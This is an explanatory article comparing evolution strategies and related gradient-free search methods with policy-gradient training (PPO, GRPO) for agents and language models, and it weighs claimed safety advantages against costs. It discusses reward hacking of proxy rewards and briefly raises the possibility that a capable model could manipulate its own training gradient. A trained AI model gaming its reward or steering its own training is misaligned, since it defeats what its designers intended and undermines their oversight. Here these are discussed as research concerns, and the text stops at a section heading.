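# Training agents by random perturbation and evolutionary search: safety advantages and costs compared with gradient-based training

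## Two ways to train a policy

Evolution strategies are a family of methods for improving a system by random variation. A program makes small random changes to the system's adjustable numbers, measures how well each changed version performs, and shifts the original towards the changes that did well. Engineers have used such methods since the 1960s, first on physical objects and later on neural networks. Almost everyone, however, trains neural networks by backpropagation, a procedure that computes how a small change in each of a network's numbers would change its output. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, normally relies on backpropagation too. Interest in evolution strategies revived in 2017, and again from 2025, when several groups tried them on large language models. Some researchers argue that they are safer than the usual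 reinforcement learning, or that they produce networks that are easier to understand. Others expect them to exploit a badly chosen score just as much, and to cost more.

### Policy, weights, reward, episode

A policy is the rule that turns an agent's readings of its environment and its own body into actions. For example, the policy of a simulated two-legged walker might turn 20 readings from the simulator at every time step (joint angles, speeds, the tilt of the body) into torques for the walker's 4 motors. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on reinforcement learning, distinguishes deterministic policies, which always give the same action for the same readings, from stochastic policies, which give each possible action a probability and then draw one.

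In this example the policy is a small neural network. The 20 readings feed 16 internal units, which feed the 4 motors. Each connection multiplies its input by an adjustable number, and each internal unit and motor output adds another. These 404 numbers are the weights, or parameters, and training means finding good values for them. A typical policy in 2017 had about a million parameters, according to OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017). A large language model has billions.

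The reward is a number given after each step, such as the distance the walker just moved forward. An episode, or rollout, is one complete run from the starting position until the walker falls or 1,000 steps have passed. Its score is the sum of its rewards. Most environments involve chance, so the aim is a high average score.

Language models fit the same scheme. The question and the text so far are the observation, the next token (a word or piece of a word) is the action, and a whole answer is the episode. The model often receives a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

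### Noise in the actions

Training is hard because a program usually cannot calculate directly how each weight affects the score, which depends on a simulator whose inner workings the program cannot access. The score can also change abruptly, as when a slightly larger torque tips the walker over. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) points out that adding noise solves both problems. The average score over many random variations changes smoothly with the weights even where the score of a single run does not, and a program can estimate the slope of that average from samples. The two ways of training differ in where they add the noise.

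Policy gradient methods put it in the actions. The network computes a torque for each motor, and the program adds a small random number to each before applying it. It records the readings, the action and the reward at every step, over a batch of episodes. For each recorded action it then estimates the advantage, meaning how much better things went after this action than they go on average from the same position. Backpropagation comes last. For every weight, it computes whether an increase would make the recorded action more or less probable, and the program moves the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less so. In symbols, the estimated direction of improvement is

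$$\hat g = \text{average over steps of } \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat A$$

where θ stands for the weights, π(a | s) for the probability of action a given readings s, and  for the estimated advantage. If random noise made the left knee push harder at step 300 and the walker then stayed up longer than usual, the update raises the network's torque for that knee whenever similar readings come in. The derivative runs through the network only. A policy gradient method needs no derivative of the simulator or of the reward, and in that respect it knows as little about the score as evolution strategies do.

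Two methods of this kind dominate language model training, according to Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. The older is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several update steps on one batch of episodes, but observed that this often damaged the policy. PPO therefore divides the probability of each recorded action under the new weights by its probability under the old ones. Moving this ratio in the direction the advantage favours improves the objective only up to a limit, typically a change of 20 per cent up or down. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, training averaged −0.39 without the limit and 0.82 with it.

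PPO usually estimates advantages using a value function, a learned predictor of the score to come from any given position. For a language model, this can require a second large network. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does not use a value function. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a close relative of PPO with a very similar objective. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, 64 in the original paper. The program scores each answer, subtracts the group's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token in the answer as its advantage. If 16 of 64 answers are correct, each token of a correct answer gets about +1.73 and each token of a wrong one about −0.58. A mistake in the middle of a correct answer therefore gets the same advantage as the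 steps that corrected it. GRPO normally also penalizes the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model.

### Noise in the weights

Gradient-free search adds noise to the network's weights rather than to its actions. The program draws 404 random numbers, one for each weight, adds them to the weights, and lets the altered network control the walker for a whole episode. It records the total score and can discard all other data from the episode. Then it restores the original weights, draws new noise and repeats, perhaps a hundred times.

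Algorithms differ in how they use the hundred scores. Evolution strategies average the noise, giving more weight to the draws that scored well, and move the original network a small step in the resulting direction. A genetic algorithm keeps the best-scoring networks and mutates copies of them. Random guessing, the crudest method, draws complete sets of weights from scratch and keeps the best. Unlike selection, averaging can improve the original network even when every noisy copy scores worse, as Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026). Researchers also call these methods zeroth-order, because they use the score but not its derivatives.

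OpenAI described the two methods as guess and check on actions and guess and check on parameters. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, action noise requires 4,000 separate random draws for the walker, one per motor per step, and makes it look as if it has a tremor. Weight noise requires 404 draws, all made before the first step. Each copy of the walker then behaves consistently throughout the episode, so one may limp and another take long strides.

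This affects how hard it is to assign credit. With action noise, 4,000 random nudges contribute to one total, and the program has to work out which of them helped. Salimans and colleagues showed that the variance of a simple policy gradient estimate grows nearly in proportion to the number of steps, while the corresponding term for evolution strategies does not depend on the number of steps. The argument assumes that no single action has much influence on the total. Policy gradient methods can reduce the problem by discounting distant rewards or using a value function, but this risks biasing the estimate when actions have long-lasting effects. Weight noise is useful only if changing the weights changes the behaviour. Salimans and colleagues found that in some Atari games, perturbed networks tended to repeat one action whatever was on the screen. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, random button presses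 occasionally fetch the first key, but random networks almost never do.

The two approaches also have different network and hardware requirements. Backpropagation needs derivatives, and it must keep the network's intermediate results, its activations, in memory until it has used them. Policy gradient methods also need a record of each step, though GRPO does not need a separate reward for each one. Weight noise requires only running the network forwards and getting a score at the end, so the network can contain parts with no derivative. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a language model that computes entirely in whole numbers. Parallel machines need to exchange only the scores, since each can regenerate the others' noise from a shared random seed.

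None of this makes an episode more informative. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, note that both approaches have access to the same states, actions and rewards, and that it is an open question which uses them better. Evolution strategies ignore nearly all of this data.

The two methods are closely parallel when they train language models. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) sets out their update rules together. Both subtract a mean score and divide by a standard deviation, but GRPO does this across several answers from one model, and evolution strategies do it across several slightly different models. GRPO also samples its tokens at random, whereas Qiu and colleagues had each perturbed model pick its most probable token every time, so all differences in score came from the weights.

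### Origins

The method was first used to improve physical objects by experiment, without neural networks or a computer model. In 1964 three students at the Technical University of Berlin, Peter Bienert, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, were looking for body shapes with low drag. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) describes the decisive experiment, which they carried out that June on a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow. They changed all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random, and kept the new setting if it was no worse. Otherwise they went back to the old one. This worked better than either adjusting one variable at a time or following an estimated gradient. A later application produced a hot-water nozzle with such a strange shape that it took a while before anyone understood why it worked so well. In his 1965 thesis, Schwefel found that a version with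 small discrete changes could get stuck where every neighbouring setting was worse, which led to the use of Gaussian noise that is still standard. Specialists in numerical optimisation were unimpressed, above all by a variant that discarded the parent settings even when they were better than their offspring.

Later work on "natural" evolution strategies replaced the choice of winners with a weighted sum over all candidates. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used this form to train game-playing and walking policies on more than a thousand processors at once. Most researchers still assumed that the approach would not work for models with billions of weights. From 2025, Qiu and colleagues applied it to all the weights of language models of that size, using only 30 noisy copies per update where earlier work had used thousands. Sarkar and colleagues used a kind of noise that needed less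 computation, and ran more than a million copies per update on a smaller model. By September 2026, *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) had reported tests of this variant on models of up to 14 billion weights.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The walker's designer wants it to walk properly, but that is hard to write as a formula. Suppose she awards a point whenever a sensor in either foot registers contact with the ground, because a walking body puts its feet down regularly. Her formula is a proxy reward, which training optimises in place of what she wants. A policy that balances on one leg and drums the other foot on the floor would collect more points than any real gait. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy in a way the designer did not intend.

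Both kinds of training could produce a policy that earns points through extra foot contacts. Under action noise, a random twitch occasionally makes a foot touch the ground twice. Its advantage is positive, so backpropagation makes such twitches more likely. Under weight noise, one of the hundred copies may have a slight tremor in the ankle, and its extra points pull the average towards its weights. The count of contacts is the only information about walking in either calculation. The disagreement is over whether the two methods reach such policies equally often, and how else they change the network during training.

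There are four arguments for gradient-free search. First, it exerts limited optimisation pressure, so it may stop short of the extreme policies that exploit a flawed score. Second, Qiu and colleagues argue that evolution strategies tend to find solutions that still score well under noise, because they optimise the average score over many noisy copies, and a hack seldom has neighbours that score as highly. Third, a model capable enough to understand its own training might choose its outputs to steer the gradient that backpropagation computes from them, and gradient-free search computes no such gradient. The fourth argument is a hope that random variation leads to networks with simpler or better organised internals, which people could check more easily.

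Critics say evolutionary search has three drawbacks. First, it needs more trials. On most Atari games, Salimans and colleagues used 3 to 10 times as much data as a standard policy gradient method to match its final performance. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) also calls standard evolution strategies computationally intensive for language models. Second, it finds unintended solutions. *Back to Basics* (2018) reports Atari games on which evolution strategies learned to exploit the environment. Third, it may damage abilities that a model already had, as *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) claims. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) disputes this and attributes the damage to overfitting to the training set.

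## How the search algorithms work, step by step

Every algorithm in this family takes as input a network whose weights it can change and a program that runs the network and returns a score. The algorithms differ mainly in where they centre the next perturbations and how much information from the scores they carry forward.

### Random guessing

Random guessing draws each set of weights independently of earlier results and returns the best network drawn. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) used it in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* to measure how hard some popular test tasks are. They drew every weight of a very small network, with at most 63 weights, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They ran the network for 20 episodes and recorded its average score, then repeated this process 10,000 times for each task and network design.

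One of the tasks was CartPole, in which a cart has to move left or right to keep a pole balanced. More than 3 per cent of the simplest networks, which had no internal units, solved it without any training. If each randomly drawn network succeeds with probability p, N draws produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the first success takes 1/p draws on average. At 3 per cent, the first success takes about 33 draws on average, and 100 draws produce at least one success about 95 per cent of the time.

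The method fails when p is tiny. In Pendulum, where a motor has to swing a rod upright and hold it there, the best network averaged −635, far below the −140 or so that counts as solving the task. Each draw is independent of the earlier ones, so coming close on one doesn't improve the next. Oller and colleagues write that the approach also appears to be limited with large networks, such as those that play Atari games from the screen.

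### A genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm uses the scores to decide where to look next. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, evolved networks with more than 4 million weights to play Atari games. Their program began with 1,000 random networks and then repeated four steps:

1. Run each network for one episode and record its score.
2. Keep the 20 best as parents.
3. Create 1,000 offspring. For each one, pick a parent at random, copy it, and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to every weight.
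4. Carry the best network over unchanged.

A lucky episode can put a mediocre network on top, so the program ran the ten leading candidates for 30 more episodes before choosing the one to carry over. The final output was the highest-scoring network chosen this way across all generations. Many genetic algorithms also mix the weights of two parents, but this one did not, so selection acted on whole networks. If a mutation improved how the walker moved its knee but worsened how it moved its ankle, the program kept both changes or neither. With selection, the genetic algorithm scored higher than random guessing on all 13 Atari games in the study, using about the same amount of play.

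Such and colleagues used a maze to show where the algorithm fails. A wheeled robot gets more reward the closer it is to the goal in a straight line, but the direct route leads into dead ends. To get out, the robot has to move away from the goal for a while. Networks that do this score worse, so selection removes them, and the algorithm got stuck in a dead end. It found the goal once the researchers replaced the reward with a measure of novelty, which was the average distance between the robot's final position and the 25 nearest final positions that other networks had reached.

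It was also slow at teaching a simulated humanoid to walk. It took about 1,500 generations to pass a score that evolution strategies passed in about 100, and the researchers could not say why.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies keep one network at the centre and use the score of every noisy copy, including the bad ones, to decide where to move it. The user supplies the starting weights θ, the population size N, the noise scale σ and a learning rate α, which sets the length of each step. One update goes as follows:

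1. For each copy i from 1 to N, draw a noise vector ε_i, which holds one standard normal number for every weight.
2. Run the network with weights θ + σε_i and record its score R_i.
3. Convert the scores to z-scores: subtract the mean of the N scores and divide by their standard deviation. Call the results Z_i.
4. Move the central weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

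Each copy moves the centre towards its noise if it scored above average, and away from it if it scored below. Qiu and colleagues use this form. Salimans and colleagues also divide the sum by σ, a constant that can be included in α instead. The output is the central network after the last update. That exact network may never have run an episode during training, because the loop scores only noisy copies.

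A case with two weights is small enough to work by hand. Let both weights start at 0, let the reward be −(θ₁ − 1)², and let σ be 0.1. The reward is highest when the first weight equals 1, and it ignores the second weight altogether. Suppose the program draws these four noise vectors:

| Noise ε | Weights of the copy | Reward | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.05) | −0.8100 | 1.24 |
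| (−1, 0.5) | (−0.1, 0.05) | −1.2100 | −1.29 |
| (0.5, −1) | (0.05, −0.1) | −0.9025 | 0.66 |
| (−0.5, 1) | (−0.05, 0.1) | −1.1025 | −0.61 |

The mean reward is about −1.006 and the standard deviation is about 0.158. For the first weight, the average of z-score times noise is (1.24 + 1.29 + 0.33 + 0.30)/4, or about 0.79. For the second weight, it is (0.62 − 0.64 − 0.66 − 0.61)/4, or about −0.32. The step is α(0.79, −0.32). With α = 0.1, the weights become (0.079, −0.032) and the reward rises from −1 to about −0.85.

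The second weight moved although it has no effect on the reward. In these four draws, the copies with a lower second weight happened to do better because of their first weight, and the formula does not separate the two weights' effects. Such coincidences average out over many draws, but slowly. The typical accidental step for an irrelevant weight is α/√N, which is half of α with 4 copies and 18 per cent of α with 30. In a large network, every irrelevant weight makes a small random move at every update, and researchers disagree about how much this drift harms a model's other abilities.

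Salimans and colleagues reduced the error by testing noise in opposite pairs, ε and −ε, which is called mirrored sampling. If the second draw in the example had been (−1, −0.5), the exact opposite of the first, the second weight would have stayed at 0. The error cancels completely here because there are only two weights and the two pairs are perpendicular and equal in length. With a million weights, complete cancellation would take more pairs than it is practical to test.

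They also replaced scores with ranks, so that one extreme score could not dominate an update. They shrank the weights slightly at each step (weight decay), because noise of a fixed size has little effect on a network whose weights have grown very large. They tried adjusting σ during training and saw no benefit.

The method needs noise that changes behaviour in useful ways. On Atari, many perturbed networks repeated a single action. Virtual batch normalisation remedied this by making untrained networks more sensitive to small changes in the image. It rescales the signals inside the network using statistics from a fixed set of screens chosen at the start. The genetic algorithm worked without this technique.

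Averaging causes a different failure. In the maze, evolution strategies got stuck in 8 of 10 runs before a narrow corridor that the genetic algorithm always passed. Such and colleagues believe this happened because evolution strategies improve the average score of the noisy copies. If one copy gets further down the corridor but most of its neighbours hit the walls, the centre does not move towards it, whereas a genetic algorithm needs only one successful copy. So the preference for solutions that tolerate noise, which supporters hope will steer the search away from fragile hacks, can also keep it from a good solution that small changes would ruin.

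### Augmented random search

Mania and colleagues wanted the simplest method that could solve the standard simulated-robot tasks, so they dropped the neural network. Instead, each motor's torque is a weighted sum of the readings, so the walker would need 80 weights (20 readings times 4 motors) rather than 404. All weights start at zero. In each round the program draws N random directions and runs two episodes for each direction δ, one with the weights shifted along δ and one with them shifted equally far the opposite way. It then moves the weights along each direction in proportion to the difference between the two scores.

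This basic version is at least 50 years old, and researchers have rediscovered it under several names. Augmented random search adds three things to it. It divides each step by the standard deviation of the scores, because the scores vary far more once the robot can walk and a slight disturbance can trip it. Without the division, the steps for a simulated humanoid would have been a thousand times larger at round 300 than at the start. It also rescales the readings to a common range. Otherwise a reading that varies between 90 and 100 would make the policy much more sensitive to noise in its weights than one that varies between −1 and 1. Finally, it ranks the directions by the better of their two scores and uses only the top b of them. The full update is

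$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{b\,s}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\left[r_k^{+} - r_k^{-}\right]\delta_k$$

where M is the table of weights, s is the standard deviation of the 2b scores used in the update, and r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores with the noise added and subtracted. The output is the final M.

Mania and colleagues preferred this division to the ranks that Salimans and colleagues used, because ranks change the direction of the update and make it hard to tell what the algorithm is optimising.

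The clearest failure came from the reward. The humanoid earned 5 points for every step on which it had not fallen, so standing still for 1,000 steps was worth almost 5,000 points. Attempts to walk usually ended in an early fall and scored much less, so the search settled on robots that stood still. The researchers fixed this by removing the bonus from the proxy reward during training, without changing the algorithm. Results also depended on chance. Over 100 repetitions with different random numbers, the method succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on most robots, but only 20 per cent on a two-legged walker.

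### CMA-ES

The algorithms so far give every weight noise of the same size, independently of the others. If the score improves only when two weights rise together, for example, most of that noise points the wrong way. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) adapts the shape of the noise during the search. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) describes the loop. The program draws a population of candidates from a normal distribution, ranks them by score, and moves the centre to a weighted average of the better half. It then stretches the distribution along the directions in which the good candidates lay and in which the centre has recently moved. It also increases the overall noise scale when successive moves of the centre point the same way, and reduces it when they cancel out.

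The default population for d weights is small, 4 + 3 ln d rounded down, which gives 22 for the walker's 404 weights. Tracking the shape of the search distribution takes much more memory and computation. It requires a table with d rows and d columns, which has about 163,000 entries for the walker and 10¹⁸ for a model with a billion weights, and the work for each new candidate also grows with d². CMA-ES can also end in a local optimum, and it controls the noise scale poorly when scores are very noisy.

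To use CMA-ES on language models, researchers have to search over far fewer numbers. *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) did this with low-rank adapters, small matrices that engineers add to a model's frozen weights and train in their place. It decomposed each adapter into directions and a strength for each direction, and let CMA-ES adjust only the largest strengths. The method still used gradients at the start, because the adapters first went through ordinary supervised training on worked examples. That training fixed the directions that CMA-ES could then amplify or weaken. The search still worked less well when it had more to adjust. Adapters of rank 64 learned more slowly and ended less accurate than adapters of rank 4 to 32.

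### Storing seeds in place of noise

Plain evolution strategies need a random number for every weight of every copy, though they don't need a table of size d². For 30 copies of a model with 7 billion weights, that is 210 billion random numbers, which take up 420 gigabytes at two bytes each, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model itself.

A program needs to store almost none of this noise. A computer produces random-looking numbers by applying a fixed formula to a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The program can therefore keep only the seed and regenerate the noise when needed. This allowed Salimans and colleagues to have their processors exchange only scores. In a policy gradient method, each processor would have had to send a derivative for every weight.

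Such and colleagues stored each network as a list of random seeds. A genetic algorithm produces a network by adding a series of random mutations to a random starting network, so one seed for the starting network and one for each mutation are enough to reconstruct it. The length of the list depends on the number of generations, not the size of the network, so they could store a 4-million-weight network in a few thousand bytes. This does not work as general compression, because a network trained in any other way has no such list.

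Qiu and colleagues applied this technique to language models and also avoided keeping a second copy of the model. Their program goes through the network one layer at a time, generating each layer's noise from the seed and adding it to the weights in place. After the perturbed model has answered the training questions, the program generates the same noise again and subtracts it. The perturbation therefore needs extra memory for only one layer. The update at the end of each round also adds one seed's contribution to one layer at a time.

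Each perturbed model always picked its most probable token (greedy decoding), which also helped because no copy could earn a high score through a lucky choice of words. The same settings, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005, worked for seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The researchers left out ranks, mirrored sampling and weight decay to test the bare method.

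### EGGROLL's low-rank noise

Seeds save memory but do not make the perturbed models run faster. A graphics processor is efficient when it fetches a weight from memory once and uses it for many inputs, as when one model answers a thousand questions in parallel. If a thousand different copies answer one question each, the processor has to fetch a separate set of weights for every answer. Qiu and colleagues avoided this inefficiency by having each copy produce hundreds of answers, but this limits the number of different copies.

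Sarkar and colleagues changed the noise instead. Most of a network's weights sit in matrices. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, standard evolution strategies draw mn random numbers. Their method, EGGROLL, draws a thin matrix A with m rows and r columns and another, B, with n rows and r columns, and multiplies them:

$$E = \frac{1}{\sqrt r}\,AB^{\top}$$

The noise for each m × n matrix takes (m + n)r numbers, where the rank r can be as low as 1. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 1, that is 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Dividing by √r keeps the typical size of the noise the same at any rank.

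The speed comes from the way this noise passes through a layer. If u is the input to the layer and M its unperturbed weights, the output of a perturbed copy is

$$u(M+\sigma E)^{\top} = uM^{\top} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt r}\,(uB)A^{\top}$$

The product uMᵀ takes the most computation, but it uses the same weights for every copy, so the processor can compute it for all of them together. The rest takes little computation. With r = 1, uB is a single number, and the program adds a multiple of A to the output. For models with billions of weights and large populations, Sarkar and colleagues report that training is about a hundred times faster than with standard evolution strategies, and reaches up to 91 per cent of the speed of running the unperturbed model. In one comparison on a single processor, a model with 1.5 billion weights could produce 1,024 answers at once under EGGROLL, each from a different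 perturbation, against 64 under GRPO.

Each copy's noise matrix has rank r, but the update sums N of these matrices, so its rank can reach Nr or the full rank of the weight matrix, whichever is smaller. In all the paper's experiments, the update reached full rank. A low-rank adapter, by contrast, limits the total weight change over all of training to rank r.

The drawback is that the entries of E are no longer independent, and extreme values are more common than in Gaussian noise. The update formula still treats the noise as Gaussian. Sarkar and colleagues prove that this approximation becomes exact as the rank grows and, under certain conditions, as the network grows. When they trained a language model from scratch, they still needed large populations, even though each copy takes few resources to run.

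### RandOpt

The latest of these algorithms, RandOpt, returns to the crudest method, random guessing. Gan and Isola (2026) tried it on language models in *Neural Thickets*. Unlike Oller and colleagues, they centred the guesses on the weights of a model that had already gone through ordinary training. RandOpt makes no successive updates.

1. Draw N seeds and give each one a noise scale from a short list.
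2. Add the corresponding noise to the original weights and score each perturbed model on a small set of training questions.
3. Keep the seeds of the K best models.
4. To answer a new question, run all K models and return the answer that most of them give.

In a typical run, N was 5,000 and K was 50. No trial depends on the result of another, so with enough processors all 5,000 can run at the same time, and the machines need to report their scores only once. The output is a committee of models. Gan and Isola found that different perturbations improve different skills, so voting helps, and the best single model did substantially worse than the committee. With the vote, RandOpt's accuracy was mostly comparable to that of PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies.

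RandOpt's main weakness is that it depends on the starting model. It achieved almost nothing around a model with random weights and little around small trained models, presumably because few of their neighbours are any better. A committee of 50 models also takes 50 times as much compute to run as one model. To avoid this, Gan and Isola had the 50 models write 25,000 answers to 500 training questions, then trained a single model on the answers to the harder questions. That model came close to the committee's accuracy, and producing it took about 2 per cent of the compute used in the search, but this last stage uses backpropagation. A majority vote also needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. For tasks such as writing stories, RandOpt would need another way to combine the models' answers.

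## How close evolution strategies are to gradient ascent

Evolution strategies are called "gradient-free" because they compute updates without taking a derivative through the network or the reward. The update may still point along the gradient, the direction in which the reward rises fastest. If it does, evolution strategies amount to gradient ascent with extra noise, and they should end at much the same policies as other methods that follow the gradient of the same reward. Otherwise, they may miss some of the policies that gradient ascent finds, as several of the safety arguments assume. How closely the update follows the gradient depends largely on the noise scale σ.

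### The smoothed objective

Let R(θ) be the average score of a network with weights θ. The average score of all its possible noisy copies, with weights θ + σε, is the smoothed objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\right] = \int R(x)\,p(x-\theta)\,dx$$

Here x runs over the weights a copy might have, and p is the Gaussian density with standard deviation σ in every direction. The centre θ appears only inside p. Moving it changes how often the program draws each x, while the score of each x stays the same. The derivative therefore falls on p, whose formula is known, and R needs no derivative. Differentiating p with respect to θ multiplies it by (x − θ)/σ². Since x − θ = σε, this gives

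$$\nabla J(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon\,R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\right]$$

Replacing the expectation with an average over N copies gives the update of the previous section, except that the earlier update uses z-scores. Subtracting a constant from every score leaves the expectation unchanged, because ε has mean zero. Dividing by the standard deviation mainly changes the length of the step. In one test on part of a language model, *EGGROLL, Unrolled* found a cosine of 0.9997 (1 means the same direction) between the average updates with and without z-scores.

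Evolution strategies perform gradient ascent on J, the expected return when the weights are randomly perturbed. Policy gradient methods use the same technique, but differentiate the probability of noisy actions rather than noisy weights.

J can have a slope even where R is flat. Suppose there is one weight, and the reward is 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. R is flat on both sides of the jump at zero, but J is the chance that a copy's weight is positive, which rises smoothly as the centre increases. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that with right-or-wrong scoring, the slope of J changes by at most 2/σ² per unit of distance.

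When a language model always picks its most probable token and earns 1 or 0 for the answer, a tiny change to the weights usually leaves every answer unchanged. The ordinary gradient of that score is therefore zero almost everywhere, and only the smoothed score, which averages over random perturbations of the weights, has a useful gradient. GRPO instead computes its gradient from the probabilities of sampled tokens, which change smoothly with the weights.

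### The penalty on sharp peaks

Where R is smooth, a Taylor expansion shows how J differs from it. Write g for the gradient of R at θ and H for its table of second derivatives:

$$R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon) \approx R(\theta) + \sigma\, g^{\top}\varepsilon + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\varepsilon^{\top}H\varepsilon$$

Averaging over ε removes the middle term, and the last one leaves only the diagonal entries of H:

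$$J(\theta) = R(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H) + O(\sigma^4)$$

The trace, tr(H), adds up the curvature along every weight. At a peak the reward curves downwards, so the trace is negative, and the sharper the peak, the more J falls below R. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, treats this term as a regulariser. It starts with a large σ to encourage exploration and strengthen the preference for flat regions, then reduces σ to bring J closer to the real reward.

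The penalty can change which of two peaks is higher. For example, two bell-shaped peaks might be far apart, one with height 1 and width 0.1, the other with height 0.8 and width 1. Smoothing multiplies the height of a peak of width w by (1 + σ²/w²)^(−d/2), where d is the number of weights.

| Weights | σ | Narrow peak after smoothing | Wide peak after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
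| 1 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

With one weight, the noise must be about as large as the narrow peak is wide before the wide peak scores higher than the narrow one. With 100 weights, a fifth of that noise is more than enough, because the small losses along each weight multiply.

Smoothing changes the direction of the update only where the curvature varies. In the worked example, the reward −(θ₁ − 1)² has the same curvature everywhere, so J equals R − σ² and peaks at the same place as R.

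### A noisy gradient or a cloud of policies

In the comments on *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a forum post about Qiu and colleagues' work on evolution strategies, one commenter thought that the algorithm simply estimates the gradient of the expected reward, and so would be surprised if it changed high-level behaviour such as reward hacking. A commenter later granted that this holds only as σ approaches zero. With a larger σ, the search optimises a smoothed objective, which should favour wider peaks, but the commenter doubted that reward hacks are especially fragile.

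The main evidence for the second view is now mostly of historical interest. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compared evolution strategies with finite differences, which estimate a slope by nudging each weight very slightly and dividing the change in score by the size of the nudge. It first tested both methods on artificial rewards with two weights. On a ridge that rose as it narrowed, finite differences climbed the whole way, while evolution strategies with σ = 0.12 stopped early because too many copies fell off the sides. On a slope with small peaks along it, finite differences got stuck on the first peak, while evolution strategies with σ = 0.16 passed over them all. The third reward was a hill with a hole at its summit. With σ = 0.16, the centre settled in the hole, where the reward was zero, because most of its copies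 landed on the high ground around it. This is a problem for the idea that smoothing makes policies safer, because training returns the centre and discards the copies.

They then trained networks with about 167,000 weights to control a simulated humanoid, ten with each of three methods: evolution strategies, a genetic algorithm, and TRPO, a policy gradient method that preceded PPO. All the networks scored about 6,000. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each network, ran each copy for 100 episodes, and divided the median copy's score by the original's. With noise of σ = 0.02, the networks from evolution strategies kept significantly more of their score than the others. The genetic algorithm's networks were less robust than those from evolution strategies even under the much smaller noise with which they had evolved, σ = 0.00224. They were also less robust than TRPO's networks, although TRPO adds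 no noise to the weights.

This test used the same noise under which the evolution strategies had trained, so the result confirms that they optimise J, as the formula implies. The experiment did not compare how the robots walked. Lehman and colleagues also left open whether a policy that tolerates noise in its weights copes better with noise in its surroundings or with new opponents, which would matter more for safety.

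In *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2020) replied that the contrast fades in large networks. In a network with d weights, the length of the noise vector is close to σ√d and varies by only about 0.7σ, however large d is. For the walker's 404 weights the length is about 20σ, so the copies lie on a thin shell around the centre. A finite-difference method that nudges all the weights at once in random directions divides each change in score by the length of the nudge. Because the lengths are nearly equal, this division affects only the step size, and at the same σ both methods move in nearly the same direction. They match the ordinary gradient only if the shell is so small that the reward is almost linear across it. Raisbeck and colleagues thought evolution strategies were unlikely to work well with a larger shell.

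Dailey and colleagues used evolution strategies to train a language model with 7 billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles, with σ = 0.001. Late in training, all 30 perturbed copies usually scored worse than the centre, the unperturbed model. About half would have scored better if the reward were linear across the thin shell where the copies lie. The centre still improved, partly because the copies are all about equally far from it, so downward curvature lowers their scores by roughly the same amount. Subtracting the mean score removes this shared loss and leaves the differences due to slope. To check this explanation, the researchers scored 300 directions at several distances from the centre. Directions that did relatively well far out also tended to do relatively well close in, although the correlation was weaker between distances that were further apart.

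With a smaller σ, some of the copies would again beat the centre, but training then made much less progress. The model's measured accuracy fluctuates over very short distances in weight space, and with σ = 0.0001 or 0.00025 these fluctuations hid the real differences between directions. Lehman and colleagues had made a similar point about the humanoid, whose scores are noisy. Researchers thus have a reason to use a large σ even when they aren't seeking robustness, and they get the smoothing as a side effect.

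### When the update becomes the ordinary gradient

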